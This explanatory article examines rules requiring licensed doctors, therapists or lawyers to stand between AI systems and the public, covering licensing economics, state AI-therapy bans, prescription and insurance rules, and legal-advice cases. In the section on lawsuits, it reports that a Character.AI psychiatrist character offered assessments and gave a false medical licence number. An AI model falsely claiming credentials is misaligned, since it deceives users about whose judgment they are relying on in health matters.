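# Requiring licensed professionals between AI systems and the public in medicine and law

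## What does it mean to require a licensed human between an AI system and the public?

An intermediary requirement is a rule that an AI system may serve the public in some task only through a doctor, therapist, lawyer or other licensed human. Such rules matter most in medicine and law, where governments have long reserved much of the work for licence holders and where AI systems can now draft a prescription or a legal letter at very little cost. Supporters regard the human as a safety check, while critics say the requirement makes cheaper help harder to get.

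A patient who has taken the same blood pressure tablet for three years and has no refills left ordinarily needs a licensed prescriber to authorise a renewal. An AI system may collect the patient's answers, check the dose and draft the prescription, but the draft has no legal force until the prescriber approves it. In January 2026, Utah waived that requirement for one company, the start-up Doctronic, under a regulatory sandbox, a programme that suspends certain rules for approved firms for a limited time and monitors them. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) describes the agreement as the first of its kind in the country. Medical Economics (2026) reported that Doctronic's system verifies the patient's identity, looks for contraindications (reasons why the drug would be unsafe for this person) and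 approves the refill without a physician's sign-off. It passes uncertain cases to human clinicians. According to a letter from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), the agreement covers only renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for medicines that a licensed provider has already prescribed, so a human still makes the original decision to treat.

### Licences, titles and reserved work

In *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman (1962) distinguished three levels of state control over an occupation. Under registration, people who do the work must put their names on a list, and the state cannot refuse anyone. Under certification, the state protects a title that shows training but lets anyone do the work. In most American states at the time, anyone could work as an accountant, but only people who had passed a test could call themselves certified public accountants. Under licensing,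 people need the government's permission, an occupational licence, to do the work for pay, and those who practise without one risk a fine or jail.

A profession's scope of practice defines which tasks its licensed members may legally perform and under whose supervision. The OECD's *Competition and Regulation in the Professions and Occupations* (2024) gives the example of dentistry, where rules determine which treatments are reserved for dentists and which a dental hygienist may provide. The boundary can be hard to draw. Utah's commerce department described prescription renewal as medical decision-making, while the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* described it as administrative work that slows clinics. In law, a person who does work that a state reserves to lawyers without having a lawyer's licence commits the offence of unauthorized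 practice of law. Statutes of either kind can create an intermediary requirement without mentioning AI, because if only a licensed person may do a task, software can do it only through a licensed person.

The usual justification for requiring a licensed human is that professional help is a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge well even after receiving it. A patient who recovers may have recovered anyway, and a client who loses in court may have had an excellent lawyer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, traced the problem to the fact that the expert who sells the service also diagnoses what the buyer needs. This leaves room for undertreatment (a cheap fix when the buyer needed an expensive one), overtreatment (an expensive fix when a cheap one would have worked) and overcharging (a cheap fix billed as an expensive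 one).

### Four forms of the requirement

In its strictest form, the requirement bars the AI system from doing the task itself. The professional makes the decision, and software may at most handle the paperwork around it.

Under a sign-off rule, the AI system does the work and a licensed professional approves each output before it takes effect. Human assistants have long worked on similar terms. The OECD notes that in some jurisdictions an employee without a licence may carry out regulated work under a fully licensed professional's supervision. The professional's time limits how much help reaches people. A prescriber who spends three minutes on each prescription renewal can approve twenty an hour, no matter how many the software drafts.

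In retrospective review, a professional checks the system's decisions after they take effect, either all of them or a sample. By checking one renewal in twenty, the same prescriber could cover four hundred an hour. This gives less protection when mistakes are hard to undo. A reviewer who finds a bad 90-day renewal on the third day can call the patient, but if the system gave a tenant the wrong court deadline, the tenant may have missed the real one before a reviewer finds the error.

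In the loosest form, a named professional or firm is accountable for the whole service, but no professional has to review individual cases. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, by the computer scientist Lovén (2026), proposes combining this with sign-off through a credential whose holders would be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, for every AI output they sign.

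### The economic case for licensing

The standard argument starts with the model of the used-car market in Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Buyers can't tell how good a car is, but its owner can, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers offer less, and owners of the next-best cars stop selling too.

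In Akerlof's example, car quality *x* is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer would value it at 1.5*x*, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price *p*, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell. The average car on offer therefore has quality *p*/2, which a buyer values at 0.75*p*. This is always less than the price, so nobody trades. If both sides had the same information and buyers had enough money, trade in *N* cars would create *N*/2 units of value, all of which is lost when information is unequal.

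This reasoning becomes an argument for licensing doctors when applied to consultations instead of cars. Akerlof briefly made the connection himself near the end of the paper, where he listed licensing as a remedy alongside guarantees, brand names and chain restaurants. He also warned that the private institutions that arise to solve the problem can concentrate power, with bad effects of their own.

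In 1979 the economist Leland asked whether a minimum quality standard would repair such a market. He found that it raises welfare in a number of cases but is not generally the best remedy. In Akerlof's example, if the state bars every car below quality *m*, the cars on offer at price *p* range in quality from *m* to *p*, with an average of (*m* + *p*)/2, and buyers will pay the price as long as it is no higher than 3*m*. With *m* at two-thirds, buyers who have ample money bid the price up to 2 and every permitted car sells. The market recovers about 0.44*N* of the lost 0.5*N*, but the worst third of the cars are shut out.

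If *m* rises to 1, half the cars are off the market and the total gain falls to about 0.38*N*. But the average permitted car now has quality 1.5, so its owner can charge 2.25, up from 2 under the lower standard. Sellers who already meet the standard therefore do better when it is too high for everyone else's good. This fits Leland's warning that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high.

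So a lemons problem doesn't settle whether licensing is desirable. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed with Leland that such markets are a general phenomenon, but concluded that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable. Several of Leland's stronger conclusions failed under one assumption about suppliers' costs. According to a summary of Leland's model on the blog Healthcare Economist, certification would probably do better than licensing even where licensing helps.

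In *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, Shapiro (1986) treated a licence as a rule about inputs that forces practitioners to invest in a minimum of training. The training counters moral hazard, here the temptation to skimp on work that the buyer cannot assess. Buyers who care a great deal about quality tend to benefit, at the expense of buyers who would have settled for a plainer, cheaper service. Licensing may raise total surplus if buyers cannot observe how much training a seller has, but if they can, it leaves some people worse off and nobody better off.

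Training does little about a seller's incentives, however. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which an average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a physician's family member. Physicians may like surgery less, among other possible explanations, but if the gap reflects unnecessary operations, licensed surgeons presumably performed them. The remedies that Dulleck and Kerschbamer discuss act on the incentive directly: legal liability for inadequate treatment, proof of what the expert did, or separating the doctor who prescribes a drug from the pharmacy that profits from selling it.

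### The case that licences protect the licensed

Friedman begins his objection to licensing laws by observing that the pressure for them comes from the trade, and rarely from customers whom a bad practitioner has cheated. A barber thinks about the rules of barbering every day, while a customer has a haircut now and then and will not travel to the legislature over it. Producers therefore tend to win, and once they control who may enter the trade, they can keep numbers low and prices high. In medicine, Friedman argued, the profession exercised this control mainly through admission to medical school, because a licence required a degree from an approved school and the profession's own association in effect decided which schools were approved.

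Friedman's argument about quality is the most relevant to AI. A profession judges quality by the care its members give. Friedman wanted to also count the people who get no care, and he compared the professional's view to a rule that nobody may drive anything worse than a Cadillac. He also thought that medicine had reserved for physicians a widening range of tasks that technicians could do perfectly well, which uses up physicians' hours and reduces the amount of care. A routine renewal is an obvious candidate for one of these tasks.

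Friedman wanted to abolish the licence as a condition for practising medicine. He reasoned that certification would identify good doctors for people who cannot tell them from bad ones, and that anyone who then picks an uncertified practitioner does so knowingly. But much of his evidence is anecdotal, and he conceded that an incompetent physician might set off an epidemic, which would harm people who never chose that physician. In Shapiro's model, certification can also push practitioners into excessive training to signal their quality, with a worse result than licensing or no regulation at all.

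In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler generalised the suspicion, arguing that an industry, as a rule, obtains its own regulation from the state and that the rules work mainly to its advantage. Economists now call this regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the regulated group rather than the public, although Stigler never used the phrase in that article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. He argued that industries often seek rules rather than cash because new firms rush in to share a subsidy, whereas a barrier to entry keeps them out. Industries also seek to hold back substitutes, as butter producers did with margarine. An intermediary requirement could serve a profession in both ways, since the AI system is both a new entrant and a substitute for the professional's labour.

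One of Stigler's cases concerns an older technology, the truck. When trucks began to compete with American railways, Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, and 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Across the states, weight limits were looser where railway hauls were longer and trucks threatened the railways less. His test on occupational licensing supported his theory much less. He used an occupation's size and its concentration in cities to predict when each state first licensed it, but more than half of the coefficients were not statistically significant, and he called the results "not robust".

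Later theory has not settled the dispute. *Regulation of charlatans in high skill professions* models a market in which a minimum standard lowers overall welfare because it shrinks the supply of skill, whereas Leland found the opposite for some markets. The OECD treats the public-interest and private-interest accounts as compatible, which seems right, since a rule can both screen out quacks and raise the incomes of those who pass. The size of each effect has to be measured. Kleiner and Soltas (2022), for example, estimate that licensing costs workers and consumers 12 percent of occupational surplus on average.

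### Doing the work and checking it

All of these theories concern people who do the work themselves, whereas an intermediary requirement has them check work done by software. A doctor's licence is some evidence that the doctor can take a history and choose a drug. When software has already chosen the drug, the doctor needs to notice when a fluent and confident output is wrong. People who defend the requirement by pointing to a doctor's training are claiming both that the doctor can prescribe and that the doctor can catch a machine's bad prescription, but evidence for the first claim is not necessarily evidence for the second.

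The abilities to do professional work and to review an AI system's output surely overlap. Somebody who doesn't know the normal dose of a blood pressure tablet will not spot a tenfold error in it. But the two abilities can differ. A doctor who examines a patient gathers facts, while a reviewer mostly sees what is already on the screen, which doesn't show the questions the system failed to ask. If the system is usually right, the reviewer also approves hundreds of good outputs for every bad one. This encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgment or the evidence should overrule it.

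The important figure is the reviewer's catch rate, the share of the system's errors that the reviewer finds and corrects. Suppose an AI system makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 renewals. A reviewer with a catch rate of 90 percent misses two of them, while one with a catch rate of 20 percent misses sixteen, and the patients have paid for a check that did little. An exam in diagnosis or contract law does not measure this rate, and Friedman doubted that passing an exam twenty or thirty years ago shows much about a person's ability to do even the work it was meant to test. In an opinion piece that offers no data, Lovén argues that licensing rules cannot yet express what a credential vouches for when a model supplied most of the thinking.

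Review is also a credence good, because the patient can see that a doctor approved the renewal but not whether the doctor spent three minutes on it or three seconds. A reviewer paid by the case has the same temptation to skimp that licensing was supposed to remove.

### What the requirement has to deliver

The requirement counts as oversight only if the reviewer catches more errors than they introduce by overruling correct outputs. It must also give injured patients or clients a person or firm to hold responsible, and that party needs enough control over the service to prevent the injury. Whether that party must be a licensed individual is debatable, since a company can also bear liability.

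Finally, the requirement must not leave people worse off by making help unaffordable. If the fee for sign-off means that some patients stop taking their tablets, that harm must be weighed against the errors the reviewer catches for everyone else. The fair comparison is between the AI system and the help people would otherwise get, which may be a rushed appointment or nothing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) takes this approach to a narrower question, whether Doctronic's system should have to see a patient's existing health record before it renews a prescription. It weighs the advantages of the record against the information that clinicians across the United States routinely have when they renew one.

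## Where does the law require a licensed professional today?

Most of the rules that now put a professional between AI systems and the public long predate software that could do the work. US states reserve prescribing to licensed clinicians and much legal work to lawyers, and a company that sells an AI system for either task must comply with those statutes. Since 2025, states have also passed laws that name AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, on subjects from age checks to advertising. The new laws that reserve work to professionals mostly concern therapy.

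### Bans on AI therapy

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, bars any person or company from offering therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as any service to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental health. Its list of licensed professionals ranges from clinical psychologists to music therapists but excludes physicians. When the governor signed the Act, the state licensing department's press release, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (IDFPR, 2025), presented the law as protecting patients and providers' jobs.

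Hiring a therapist to supervise a chatbot does not exempt a company from Illinois's ban. Under the Act, a licensed professional may not let an AI system make treatment decisions on its own, detect a client's emotions or hold any therapeutic conversation with a client. The system may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it.

The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. A chatbot sold as a therapist is plainly illegal in Illinois, but the law is less clear about a general-purpose chatbot that consoles somebody after a divorce. Its maker doesn't advertise therapy, but the Act leaves open whether a chatbot can be self-help material, and its definition of therapy covers any service that improves mental health. In practice, the ban probably affects products built and sold for therapy, while people in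 distress continue to use general-purpose chatbots.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars providers from offering an AI system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it, or from describing the system as a therapist, counsellor or doctor. Clinicians may use AI only for administrative work such as scheduling, billing and organising session notes, so involving a professional does not make AI-delivered care legal. They must personally check any billing records or session notes it generates for accuracy. Public schools may not use AI to do a counsellor's mental health work.

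Five more states passed laws in 2026, and trackers disagree about which of them count as bans. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) adds Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont to Illinois and Nevada, and Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026) lists the same seven. Moen's *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (2026) counts six states with laws aimed at AI therapy or mental-health chatbots. It omits Maine and Colorado but includes Utah, which permits such chatbots if they disclose that they are AI.

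The laws of Illinois, Nevada, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont ban AI therapy itself. Colorado's original bill would have made it unlawful to offer psychotherapy unless a regulated professional provided it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's (2026) summary of that version. The final act, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026), has no such clause. It restricts how therapists use AI and forbids anyone to claim that an AI system provides psychotherapy or is equivalent to a licensed therapist.

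Tennessee restricts only what developers and deployers may claim about an AI system. They may not tell the public that it is a qualified mental health professional or can do the work of one (LexBlog, 2026). In Friedman's terms, Tennessee protects a title, as states did for certified public accountants, while Illinois reserves the work itself for licensed professionals. Idaho has a similar law to Tennessee's, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*, and so does Nebraska, according to Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* that bans on misrepresenting licensed services are also common in companion bot laws. None of these restrictions on claims requires a professional between the chatbot and the user.

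The seven laws also differ on what a therapist may do with an AI system and on who enforces the rules.

| State | May a company offer AI therapy? | May a professional let AI talk to clients? | Penalty and enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Only if a licensed professional conducts it | No | Up to $10,000 per violation; state licensing department |
| Nevada | No | No | Up to $15,000 per violation; state health division; licensing boards discipline clinicians |
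| Maine | Only if a licensed professional provides it | No | Unfair Trade Practices Act; licensing boards |
| Rhode Island | Only if a licensed professional conducts it | Apparently, within an established treatment relationship | No set fine for AI breaches; state health office investigates |
| Vermont | Only if a mental health professional provides it | If the professional reviews and approves the service | Consumer Protection Act; Attorney General and private suits; professional discipline |
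| Colorado | No general ban, but no claims to provide psychotherapy | Only with the professional taking part live | Consumer protection law; licensing boards |
| Tennessee | Yes, unless advertised as a qualified professional | Not covered | $5,000 per violation, by Moen's account; private suits |

Maine follows Illinois most closely. The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) became law in April and took effect in July. The original bill included an Illinois-style fine of up to $10,000. But under the enacted law, according to the law firm Orrick, a breach may count as an unfair trade practice and can lead to discipline by a licensing board.

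Vermont allows an unlicensed therapist to offer mental health services that a company's AI system may not offer alone. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines mental health professionals to include nonlicensed psychotherapists and "any other professional who provides mental health services". The rule therefore requires a human more than a credential, so any defence of it has to rest on something other than what licensing exams test.

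The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026), as amended, differs from the Illinois law on who may talk to the client, although Moen describes it as almost a word-for-word copy of the Illinois structure. The wording is clumsy, but it seems to let an AI system hold therapeutic conversations with a consenting patient whom a professional has agreed to treat. The professional remains responsible for clinical judgement and "reasonable therapeutic oversight", but not for the vendor's algorithms or their outputs. This resembles the loosest form of the requirement, in which a professional is accountable but does not have to review each case. The Act fully exempts tools that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared.

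Colorado is much stricter on this point. An AI system may talk to a client there only while the therapist takes part in real time, and the act specifies that reading the exchange afterwards does not count. Because the therapist has to be present for every conversation, the software does not let them treat more people than before.

California's legislature passed SB 903, a bill by Senator Steve Padilla, who wanted AI to be able to support clinicians and handle administration but not practise psychotherapy (Ibarra, 2026, *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*).

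### Prescriptions and insurance denials

Under the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law to administer it, and state law determines who that is. The states also make it a crime to practise medicine without a licence, which in California can bring a fine of up to $10,000 and imprisonment. An AI system's draft prescription therefore still needs a prescriber's approval unless an exemption like Utah's applies.

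The Healthy Technology Act (H.R. 238), which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would change the federal part of this arrangement. An AI system would count as a practitioner if a state statute authorised it to prescribe the drug in question and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee. Even if Congress passed it, only humans could prescribe in states without such a statute.

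A narrower rule applies to health insurers, which decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they pay for it. Many use software to sort the requests. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI systems from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical question, may make that decision, and they must consider the patient's history and circumstances. The state's Department of Managed Health Care and Department of Insurance enforce the rule, and a health plan that wilfully breaks it commits a crime. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have passed similar laws.

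California's SB 1120 requires a physician's review when an insurer refuses treatment, where the insurer's interest conflicts with the patient's. An insurer saves money by refusing a treatment, so a system it tunes might refuse too often. A wrongful approval costs the insurer money and usually does the patient less harm. The law is therefore better targeted than a rule requiring a professional for every output, but it still depends on the physician examining each case carefully, and it sets no minimum time for doing so.

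### Why adding a doctor lightens device regulation

In US device law, a professional's involvement can free software from regulation. The FDA regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device, and the maker may have to obtain the agency's clearance before selling it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

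- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from tests and monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It gives its recommendations to a health care professional.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

Suppose a company builds a program that reads a patient's record and recommends a blood pressure drug. If the company sells it to doctors and the program explains the basis for its recommendation, the FDA may have no authority over it. If the company sells it directly to patients, that exemption doesn't apply, and the program generally counts as a medical device. A start-up can therefore avoid the cost of showing a regulator that its software works by selling it to doctors instead of patients.

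This makes sense if the doctor's review is about as good as the regulator's would have been. But the statutory test is whether the software makes review possible, and nobody has to show that doctors do the review or what share of errors they catch. In 2022 guidance, the FDA discussed automation bias and took the position that software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because a doctor in a hurry has too little time to weigh other information. The agency relaxed parts of that guidance in January 2026, including its treatment of software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options.

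### Legal advice from software

Statutes on the unauthorized practice of law define the practice loosely, and courts were applying them to software long before chatbots. In California, the offence is a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $1,000. The usual distinction is between giving general information, which anyone may do, and applying the law to a particular person's situation. A printed book of forms counts as general information, but a program that asks about a user's debts and then chooses which legal exemptions to claim seems closer to practising law.

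In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court held that the company behind a bankruptcy website had engaged in the unauthorized practice of law. A man had paid for access to the site, which used his answers to fill in his bankruptcy petition and select his exemptions. The court rejected the owner's defence that customers were merely using software, because the program made choices that called for legal judgement. Drafting a reply to an eviction notice, as a modern chatbot can, calls for at least as much legal judgement.

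Texas responded differently to a similar case. In 1999, a federal judge barred the sale there of *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that helped people fill in wills, leases and other forms. Within months, the state legislature amended its definition of legal practice to exclude computer software and similar products, provided that they carry a clear and conspicuous statement that they are no substitute for a lawyer's advice. An appeals court then lifted the ban. Legislators had form-filling programs in mind, but the exception requires only a disclaimer and does not limit how much judgement the software exercises. A maker of legal chatbots could reasonably argue that the exception covers its product too.

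England reserves much less legal work for licensed professionals than American states do. The Legal Services Act 2007 requires authorisation for only six activities, including conducting litigation, appearing in court, and preparing certain property and probate documents. Anyone may give legal advice for pay, so no solicitor needs to be involved when an AI system tells an English tenant how to answer a landlord. Doing reserved work without authorisation or an exemption is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

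The Act expressly exempts employees who do some kinds of reserved work, such as preparing property documents, under an authorised person's supervision. It has no equally clear exemption for litigation. In *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* (2025), the High Court held that an unauthorised employee may support a solicitor who conducts litigation but may not conduct it, even under supervision. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in March 2026 and accepted that such an employee may do the work on behalf of an authorised lawyer who remains responsible for it.

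Software is not an employee, so the ruling doesn't settle what an AI system may do. But the English regulator had already accepted a comparable arrangement. In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts through the courts, on the basis that named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces.

### Suits against chatbot companies

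Regulators and private parties have begun to test whether the older statutes apply to chatbots. Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI, whose users create and talk to chatbot characters, is based on a false claim to be licensed. According to MGM Law's *Curb Your AI* (2026), state investigators talked to a character described as a doctor of psychiatry, which had had more than 45,000 interactions with users. It offered a mental health assessment and gave a false medical licence number. In May 2026 the State Board of Medicine sued to stop the company from practising medicine unlawfully. The false number strengthens the state's case, but a ruling based on it would do little to settle whether a chatbot may give the same advice if it is open about having no licence.

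The insurer Nippon Life went further in March 2026, when it sued OpenAI over the legal help itself. It had settled a disability claim with a woman who later consulted ChatGPT about reopening it. The complaint alleges that she dismissed her lawyer and filed many meritless motions with the chatbot's help, and that by helping her OpenAI practised law in Illinois without a licence. Nippon Life asked for $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. OpenAI responded that the complaint has no merit.

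The plaintiff, Nippon Life, is the user's opponent and had to pay lawyers to answer the motions. Most arguments for licensing concern the client who cannot judge the advice, but bad legal advice also burdens courts and other parties. But an insurer has its own reasons to prefer that people it has settled with do not get cheap legal help. A court that ruled for Nippon Life would need a way to tell harmful filings from merely unwelcome ones.

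The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took another approach to DoNotPay, which had advertised its subscription service as a robot lawyer. The FTC enforces consumer protection law, and its case was about advertising, although MGM Law describes the outcome as an injunction against the unauthorized practice of law. The agency alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. Under an order that became final in February 2025, the company had to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. It doesn't have to hire a lawyer, but it may not claim to match one without evidence that its work is good enough, evidence that licensing does not require from lawyers.

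A New York bill, S7263, would rely on private lawsuits instead. Workplace Privacy Report explains that the bill would make a business liable when its chatbot gives advice that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it. The bill covers law and many health professions, including medicine, pharmacy, nursing and psychology. Users could sue for their actual losses, and for legal fees if the violation was wilful. Companies that only license their technology to the business would not be liable. MGM Law noted in May 2026 that New York had advanced legislation of this kind.

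Under S7263, telling users that they are talking to a chatbot would not be a defence, whereas in Texas legal software needs only a clear disclaimer. The two rules rest on different views of what the public can handle. The Texas rule respects people's choice if they can understand a warning and act on it. But if professional help is a credence good, users who read the warning learn that they are taking a risk and still cannot judge how large it is. S7263 would not necessarily bring in a professional, however, because a business that feared lawsuits might program its chatbot to refuse.

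### Competence instead of a licence in the EU

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include many medical devices, systems that triage emergency patients, and systems that help judges research and interpret the law. The maker must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority".

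The EU AI Act's oversight duty does not require a licensed professional. A hospital could meet it with a trained technician who knows how a triage system tends to fail, though national medical law may still require a doctor to make the decision itself. The duty is to oversee the system, and for most uses no one has to approve each output. National authorities can fine companies up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties until December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

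The European wording comes closer to describing the ability a reviewer needs, since a person can hold a medical licence and know nothing about how a particular system fails. It is also harder to enforce, because competence has no agreed test and no register that an inspector can quickly check, as there is for licences. A company trying to cut costs could give its staff a short course and call them competent.

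### The AI companies' own rules

AI companies also impose versions of the requirement by contract. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, prohibit using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The policies do not define appropriate involvement. After press reports that ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions, OpenAI said the model's behaviour had not changed. A person can still describe their symptoms to ChatGPT and get a detailed answer with no doctor involved.

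Under Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025, a business that uses Anthropic's models to give consumers legal, medical or insurance advice must have a qualified professional in the field review the output before it becomes final, and must disclose that it uses AI. This is a sign-off rule, although it does not mention a licence. It does not cover general wellness advice, for example about sleep or exercise.

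These policies apply even where no state has legislated, but only the company can enforce them, by cutting off a customer's access. If a clinic's chatbot harms a patient and no professional had reviewed the advice, the AI company can also blame the clinic for breaking its terms.

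## What does occupational licensing cost, and does it raise quality?

Economists have studied the effects of occupational licensing for decades, mostly in occupations very different from medicine and law, because licensing has spread widely. According to the OECD, state licensing laws covered less than 5 percent of American jobs in the early 1950s and 25 percent by the early 2010s. *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) estimates that the share of workers with a licence across 44 countries ranges from about 14 percent in Denmark to more than 40 percent in India and South Africa.

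Hartley and Kleiner also find that licensed workers earn 6 to 19 percent more than comparable unlicensed workers, depending on the method. This could be because licensed workers do better work or because licensing keeps competitors out. Some might have earned more even without a licence, because people who get one tend to differ from people who don't.

### Separating the licence from the person who holds it

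American licence holders earn about 30 percent more than other workers on average, but they are also older and better educated. To account for this, Kleiner and Soltas's *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2022) compares pay in the same occupation between states that license it and states that don't. Minnesota, for example, licenses dental assistants, and Wisconsin does not. Suppose dental assistants earn 20 percent more in Minnesota. If workers in other occupations also earn 5 percent more there, the state's higher wages explain about 5 points of the gap, and the remaining 15 or so can be attributed to the licence.

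States differ enough in which jobs they license to allow many such comparisons. Clement (2020), in *The (negative) value of a job license*, notes that half the states license carpenters and bricklayers. Forty-three license people who fish for a living, but only two license loggers.

Kleiner and Soltas used survey data on more than 600,000 workers from 2015 to 2018. They estimate that licensing an occupation raises its hourly wage by 15 percent and weekly hours by 3 percent, and reduces employment in it by 29 percent. New workers also start about a year later, presumably because they are still training.

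The method assumes that a state's decision to license an occupation is unrelated to other influences on pay and employment there. Kleiner and Soltas acknowledge that they don't fully understand why states make different choices. The fall in employment is also less certain than the rise in wages. When they compared each occupation only with similar ones in the same state, the estimated fall shrank to about 8 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

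Around one in six lawyers in the survey said they had no government licence, although every state requires one. Kleiner and Soltas think such errors make their estimates modestly too large.

### What the 12 percent loss means

Kleiner and Soltas measure the cost of licensing as a loss of occupational surplus, the total gain to workers and customers from trading an occupation's services. If a homeowner would pay up to $150 for a repair and an electrician would do it for as little as $70, the repair creates $80 of surplus, whatever price they agree on. They estimate that licensing reduces an occupation's surplus by about 12 percent on average, and that workers bear about 70 percent of the loss and consumers the rest.

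Consumers lose because licensing raises the price of a service by more than it raises the service's value to them. Kleiner and Soltas estimate that customers' higher willingness to pay offsets about 80 percent of the price increase. If licensing raises the price of a job from $100 to $115, customers value the job about $12 more and are about $3 worse off.

Licensing raises workers' wages but leaves them worse off overall, because they have to spend time training before they can earn those wages, and much of what they learn is useless if they change occupation. For every $10,000 that a licence costs a worker, higher pay returns about $6,000. People already in the occupation can still gain, because they get the higher wage and new licensing laws often exempt them from the training that later entrants must complete.

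These figures depend on assumptions about how easily workers change occupations and how readily customers switch to other services. Under the alternative assumptions Kleiner and Soltas tried, the total loss ranged from about 8 to 22 percent. The consumers' share of the loss is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so licensing may leave consumers no worse or even slightly better off.

A deeper problem for medicine and law is that the model measures quality by what customers will pay. This works well when customers can judge the service, as with haircuts. If they can't judge it even after buying it (economists call this a credence good), they may pay too little for training that protects them, or too much for training that doesn't. The model also leaves out harm to third parties, such as a passer-by hit by a badly built wall. Kleiner and Soltas calculate that, for licensing to break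 even, the benefits missing from the model would have to be at least as large as the value customers already place on the training. They consider this implausible for the occupations they studied, but concede that there is little evidence either way.

### Drivers and home repairs

Other economists have measured quality directly. *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers* (Hall, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that Uber's software tends to send the nearest driver, licensed or not. In New Jersey, both drivers licensed in New York City and unlicensed local drivers may pick up passengers. The New York licence costs at least $2,000 and requires a defensive driving course, two other courses and a fingerprint check. Houston provided a second test because Texas abolished the city's licence for Uber drivers in 2017.

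Hall and colleagues compared the drivers' star ratings and how they drove, which Uber can track through sensors, and found no consistent evidence that licensing improved either. In Houston, the drivers who started after the licence was abolished had less experience than the previously licensed drivers, but they got similar ratings and drove about as well.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears because drivers decide for themselves whether to get a licence, even though the software makes it close to random which driver a passenger gets. For this reason, the U.S. Department of Labor rated the causal evidence as low when it reviewed an earlier version of the research, Hicks's dissertation *Essays on Historical and Contemporary Occupational Licensing in the United States* (2022). In that version, the licensed New York drivers got lower ratings in New Jersey but braked hard less often.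 The department also reports that the licensed drivers in Houston got higher ratings but braked hard more often. The New York licence included a driving course, so training might explain the New York drivers' smoother driving, but so might years of practice in Manhattan traffic.

The measures are also crude. In an early draft, Hall and colleagues reported that passengers gave five stars to nearly 86 percent of trips, which leaves little room for a licence to improve the score. Fingerprint checks are meant to keep dangerous people from driving, but the rare assault that a check might prevent would hardly affect average ratings or braking. Hall worked for Uber at the time, and the company had an obvious interest in the answer, though according to the draft, Hicks and Kleiner were not under contract with it.

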